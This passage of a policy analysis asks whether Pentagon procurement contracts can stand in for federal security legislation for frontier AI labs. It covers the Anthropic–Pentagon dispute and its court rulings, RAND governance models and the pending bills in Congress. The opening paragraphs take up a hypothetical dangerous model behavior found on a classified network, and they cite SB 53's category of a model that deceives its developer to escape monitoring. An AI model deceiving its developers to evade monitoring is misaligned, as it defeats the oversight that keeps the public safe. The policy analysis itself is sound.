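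If the office agrees, the commercial team can write its own test with harmless instructions. If the test triggers the behavior, the lab has evidence from its own system and can retrain the model. It can probably publish the commercial result, as long as it does not mention how the search began. The Pentagon can also install the repaired model.

If the office refuses, a cleared executive could still order broad tests of logging on the commercial copy without giving the reason. This might work, but uncleared researchers would not know which conditions matter and could spend months testing the wrong ones. The lab could formally challenge the classification, which may take 60 days or more. It could not send the classified evidence to CAISI without permission, even though CAISI could check whether other labs' models did the same.

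The behavior might also count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to bring out that behavior. The original event on the classified network might therefore qualify even though the commercial team's later test would not, but the lab could not give California the classified details. Gillibrand's bill, which is not law, would require a report to the Pentagon within seven days.

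If the lab's managers ignored the problem, the engineer could take the classified evidence to the Pentagon's inspector general or, through authorized channels, to Congress, but could not safely give it to a journalist. The lab's customers would then depend on an official to act or on an outside researcher to discover the same behavior independently. The researcher could find it with ordinary access to the commercial copy and would be free to publish it, but would not know to look for it.

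## Can procurement replace frontier AI security legislation?

A researcher who finds a dangerous behavior in a model can publish it, but cannot make the lab guard its weights better. Congress could, by requiring every frontier lab to meet a minimum security standard. The reporting bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand takes a different route. As Vincent describes it, the bill would use the Pentagon's purchasing power to enforce standards before Congress passes any industry-wide law. Someone who thinks that contracts could do the whole job, so that no such law is needed, has to accept five premises:

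1. Labs want government work enough to accept security conditions.
2. Those conditions can reach the commercial copy of a model.
3. The standard they set is high enough to stop the attackers who matter.
4. The government will check that labs comply, and act when they don't.
5. Every lab whose models are worth stealing takes part.

The argument depends on all five. If labs accept the conditions but nobody checks that they comply, or if one leading lab doesn't accept them, a spy still has an easy target.

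### What the Pentagon's money is worth to a lab

The Pentagon's 2025 awards were capped at $200 million per lab. Anthropic's revenue has since grown so much that this sum is very small by comparison. The company's filing for a stock market listing shows revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The revenue was for the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). By November, Anthropic put its run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, at $81 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

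At that rate, Anthropic takes in $200 million in less than a day, and it needs only about 13 minutes to take in the roughly $2 million that the Pentagon first committed. Investors also offer far more than the Pentagon does. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise at least $56 billion before costs.

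However, the government can offer or take away more than its direct awards, because many of a lab's private customers are government contractors. Anthropic told a court that a full ban on business with federal agencies and defense contractors could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the government's actions against it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic was suing at the time and had a reason to stress the damage, but even a much smaller loss would exceed the $200 million award.

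The Pentagon's bargaining power also differs between labs. xAI's parent, SpaceX, launches satellites for the military, so the Pentagon can bargain with launch contracts as well as AI prototype contracts.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude provides the best evidence on whether a lab will accept the government's conditions. US defense and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024 under a usage policy looser than the public one. By January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, these limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

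In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its own staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

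On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree to the language. He said that if the company refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its usage restrictions. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei publicly refused two days later.

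On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier that might compromise its systems.

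Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under one of the laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in late March and, on August 27, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticizing it, and that the law before her did not let Hegseth make other contractors avoid a supplier. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendors.

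The D.C. Circuit reached a different result under the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, calling the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk," according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, in an opinion that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes in detail. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for its views on regulating AI. The 2018 law, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its own terms.

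The judges disagreed mainly about what had provoked the government. Lin thought it was Anthropic's public criticism, because the Pentagon had tolerated the restrictions for two years and had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force. Katsas thought it was the refusal itself. On Katsas's reading, a lab that quietly turned down a future security clause would have little protection.

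Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a military that relies on a model cannot plan properly if the supplier reserves control over some lawful uses.

The exclusion was still in force in late November. The September ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse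 cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

### What each side could afford to lose

The Pentagon could replace Claude, but the move took about seven months and needed rivals that would accept the terms Anthropic had refused. In mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). By September, 90 percent of its classified work had left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest would soon follow.

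Anthropic could afford to refuse. Its sales kept growing while it lost its classified work, but Lin's injunction limited the damage from March onward, so nobody knows how it would have fared under the full ban. Hegseth's announcement threatened far more than the loss of the Pentagon's own business. Rijo reports that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing power. All three also work for the Pentagon, and if they had obeyed Hegseth literally, Anthropic would have lost the machines that run Claude.

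The government therefore had the most power over Anthropic when it threatened the company's relations with other firms, a part of its campaign that Lin found unlawful. It had much less power as a customer deciding whether to renew an agreement, which is the position an official who wanted better security at a lab would normally be in.

The dispute is also imperfect evidence about security, because the two sides disagreed over what the military could do with Claude. Neither of the disputed restrictions affected how Anthropic protected its weights. Hegseth did not describe the models as insecure at the February meeting, and the Pentagon memorandum that justified the designation focused on the risk that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The Pentagon was willing to lose a model it admired over the right to use it freely, but it has not publicly taken a similar risk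 to make a lab protect itself better against theft.

A lab might accept a security clause more readily than a demand to drop its limits. Anthropic said that doing so would contradict its "deeply held values," whereas better security would mainly require money and time, and would keep rivals from obtaining its property. The first premise is therefore plausible for moderate conditions but doubtful for expensive ones, such as rebuilding the storage that holds a lab's weights, unless the government helps to pay.

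### How far a condition can reach

A contract can cover the commercial copy if both sides agree, and Section 1513 can arguably support a general rule that also covers that copy. The remaining legal question is how closely a condition must relate to what the government is buying.

The main recent test was President Biden's September 2021 order that agencies require COVID-19 vaccination for the employees of many federal contractors. He relied on the Procurement Act of 1949, which lets a president set policies to make government purchasing economical and efficient. The administration reasoned that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days of work.

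Federal appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits upheld orders that blocked the mandate for the states and groups that had sued. They held that the power to manage purchasing probably did not include such a public health rule. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in April 2023, finding the mandate's link to efficiency close enough. Biden withdrew the mandate the next month, and the Ninth Circuit later vacated its decision because the case was moot. The Supreme Court never settled the disagreement. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit had upheld wage and price limits for contractors because they had a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency.

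An order to secure model weights would be easier to defend than the vaccine mandate because the government, as a buyer, has a reason to care about security on the lab's own servers, where someone could tamper with a model before delivery. That reason is weaker for an unreleased model that no agency has bought. A president who ordered every contractor to protect such models would invite the objections that defeated the mandate in three circuits.

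Other routes carry less legal risk. Under Section 1513, the defense secretary can rely on a statute about AI security instead of the general wording of the Procurement Act. A single negotiated agreement is even less risky, because an agency has wide freedom to decide what it buys and on what terms.

The Constitution sets a second limit. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government may not deny someone a benefit for exercising free speech, even if the person had no right to the benefit. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), it extended this protection to independent government contractors and told courts to weigh a contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer. Lin thought this balancing test did not apply to Anthropic, because the government had gone beyond ending a contract and used its sovereign power. She added that Anthropic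 would win even if the test did apply.

In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive federal funding for fighting HIV and AIDS. The Court explained that the government may define what its money pays for, but may not use the money to control a recipient's speech outside the program.

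A rule requiring a lab to log access to its weights regulates conduct, so these cases should not prevent it. A clause forbidding the lab to publish flaws in its commercial model would be much more open to legal challenge. The second premise mostly holds, because agencies can write conditions that cover the commercial copy if those conditions concern only security and the agencies can explain how a breach would affect what they buy.

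### Whether the standard would be high enough

The Pentagon's 110 requirements for sensitive unclassified information fall short of SL4, and the stronger rules that Section 1513 could produce have no deadline.

An opt-in system also limits how much the government can ask. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) warn in the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that overly strict requirements could deter developers from taking part. Regulating by contract therefore requires a tradeoff between how strict the standard is and how many labs accept it. A statute also has to balance security against cost, but a lab cannot avoid a statute by giving up the government as a customer.

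Contracts have the advantage that the Pentagon can pay for expensive security measures as part of a purchase, such as hardware that limits how fast data can leave storage. If it bought the hardware for the whole lab, price would no longer be a reason for the lab to refuse.

### Checking and enforcing

In July the Pentagon suspended most outside checks of its contractors' cybersecurity, eight months after it began phasing in the program. By contrast, it excluded Anthropic within days of the company's refusal. The government can enforce a contract term when its leaders care about it, but they have not yet treated the theft of model weights with the same urgency.

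Even when it acted against Anthropic, the Pentagon needed a transition period of up to six months. If an inspection found that spies could easily reach a lab's commercial servers, the Pentagon might also keep using the lab's model until it had a replacement. The official responsible for suspending an insecure supplier may have staff who depend on that supplier, and can often waive the security requirement instead.

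The September ruling may have given the Pentagon a stronger sanction. The majority read the 2018 law to cover the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product so that it stops working as intended. That seems to include the risk that a foreign spy will alter a lab's weights before delivery, so the Pentagon might be able to exclude a lab that is vulnerable to this. Theft fits less well, because the Pentagon's model still works if a spy only copies the weights.

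*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, criticizes the ruling for adding to contractors' uncertainty. A company that fears exclusion over a disagreement may decide not to sell to the Pentagon, and then no security clause would bind it.

### The labs outside the contracts

The fifth premise is false today. Anthropic makes some of the most capable models in the world, and the Pentagon has excluded it. Neither Anthropic nor Meta was among the eight companies that signed agreements for classified networks in May. Even a perfect security clause in all eight agreements would not cover the servers that hold Claude.

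The Pentagon gave up much of its ability to influence how Anthropic guards its weights when it excluded the company over usage terms. Foreign spies want those weights as much as before. Civilian agencies could still buy Claude and set their own conditions, but they would have to coordinate, and Anthropic could decline their business too.

Procurement requirements can also reach new companies too late. A startup could train a frontier model with private money and have it stolen before signing its first government contract.

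### RAND's two government-led models

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that such systems work less well when any of four elements is weak: capable leadership, clear requirements, checks on compliance, or means of enforcement. They then sketched four approaches for AI. In two of them the government sets binding requirements, in one case for developers that want federal customers and in the other for every developer of high-risk models.

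| Feature | Authorization for federal use | Government-enforced standards |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | White House budget office guidance, written into purchasing rules | A new act of Congress |
| Who runs it | An AI extension of FedRAMP at the General Services Administration | A new AI safety and security institute at the Commerce Department |
| Who must comply | Developers that choose to seek federal business | All developers of high-risk general-purpose models |
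| Requirements | Three tiers, scaled to the sensitivity of the data and the possible impact | Tiers based on risk, with goals for stopping state attackers |
| Checks | Outside assessors, vulnerability scans, incident reports | Government inspections and penetration tests, incident reports, quarterly risk reports |
| Penalties | Correction plans; suspension or loss of authorization | Correction plans; graduated penalties; an order to suspend operations; public disclosure |
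| Level of security, as RAND rates it | Medium | High |
| Likelihood of compliance, as RAND rates it | Medium | High |
| Burden on industry | Varies by tier | Potentially steep |

The two remaining approaches are an industry-run certification scheme, which RAND rates medium-low for security, and voluntary cooperation with the government, which it rates low.

These ratings are researchers' judgments, based on interviews and experience in other industries, because nobody has tried either model on frontier labs. But they match the evidence from the Anthropic dispute. The federal-use model can affect only companies that want to keep selling to the government, and the worst penalty they face is losing that business.

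Its design could still improve on the Pentagon's current clauses, because the government would authorize the developer as well as its product and so could examine how the lab secures the commercial copy. But if officials chose the tier mainly by the sensitivity of the government's data, a lab whose model only summarized public documents for an agency might face light requirements, even if a thief could use the same model to attack power grids.

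The enforced model would take effect when a company develops a high-risk AI model, so Anthropic would have to comply whether or not the Pentagon bought Claude. But Mitch and colleagues expect it to burden the industry most, and a badly written standard would slow every lab at once.

### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table covers only what each would do about theft, and its last column is a judgment based on those main provisions.

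| Proposal | Main provision relevant to security | Likely effect on theft |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Could reveal weaknesses without requiring a lab to fix them |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Could make good security a condition of approval, but only late in the process |
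| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies | Could expose poor practices while a model is still in training |

Unlike contracts, all three proposals cover labs that refuse government work. None of their main provisions requires labs to reach SL4. The power to block models would help only if the regulator treated a model that is easy to steal as dangerous and blocked it for that reason.

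The MONITOR Act's timing weakens its protection against theft. A model's weights exist from the start of training, so a spy could copy them before the lab applied for approval. A lab might also keep its best model for internal use and never seek approval for it.

The SAFE AI draft would put officials where they could see who has access to the weights. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but this would not address a thief who deliberately uses a stolen model for an attack. The draft would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which might give security teams time to catch up. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

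The bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so California's SB 53 would still apply. It already requires the largest labs to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it lets them choose the level of protection.

### Speed, waivers and public comment

Hegseth's memorandum on lawful use is good evidence that a buyer can act quickly. Seven weeks after signing it, he was enforcing the new contract term against a leading lab. He could have issued a similar memorandum on protecting model weights. Changing contract terms is much slower when the Pentagon works through formal regulations, as it did with CMMC.

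An agency can also tighten terms in the next agreement as attackers improve, and test requirements on a few willing labs before anyone imposes them on the rest. Congress would find it much harder to correct a mistake in a statute, although it could leave technical details to a regulator. Contracts are the most practical place to start for a government that wants better security next year.

A defense secretary can remove a security term from a contract as quickly as he added it, and may have reason to if a favored lab objects. A regulator that does not use the models would have less of a conflict of interest, though it might be weak or understaffed. Congress could reduce the risk of favoritism in either system by requiring officials to report every waiver.

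Negotiated agreements and internal memoranda do not normally go through public comment, though a formal change to the Pentagon's purchasing rules usually would. Skipping comment saves months, but outside engineers cannot point out, for example, that a clause protects finished weights but not the copies saved during training. Labs without government contracts also cannot object to terms that may later become the standard for the whole industry.

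Contracts could therefore improve security at the labs that sign them, but they cannot replace a law that covers the others. A short statute could require anyone who trains a sufficiently capable model to meet a minimum standard for protecting it, while leaving agencies free to demand more from their suppliers. Anthropic would then have to give Claude's weights the same basic protection during a lawsuit against the Pentagon as it would while working for it.
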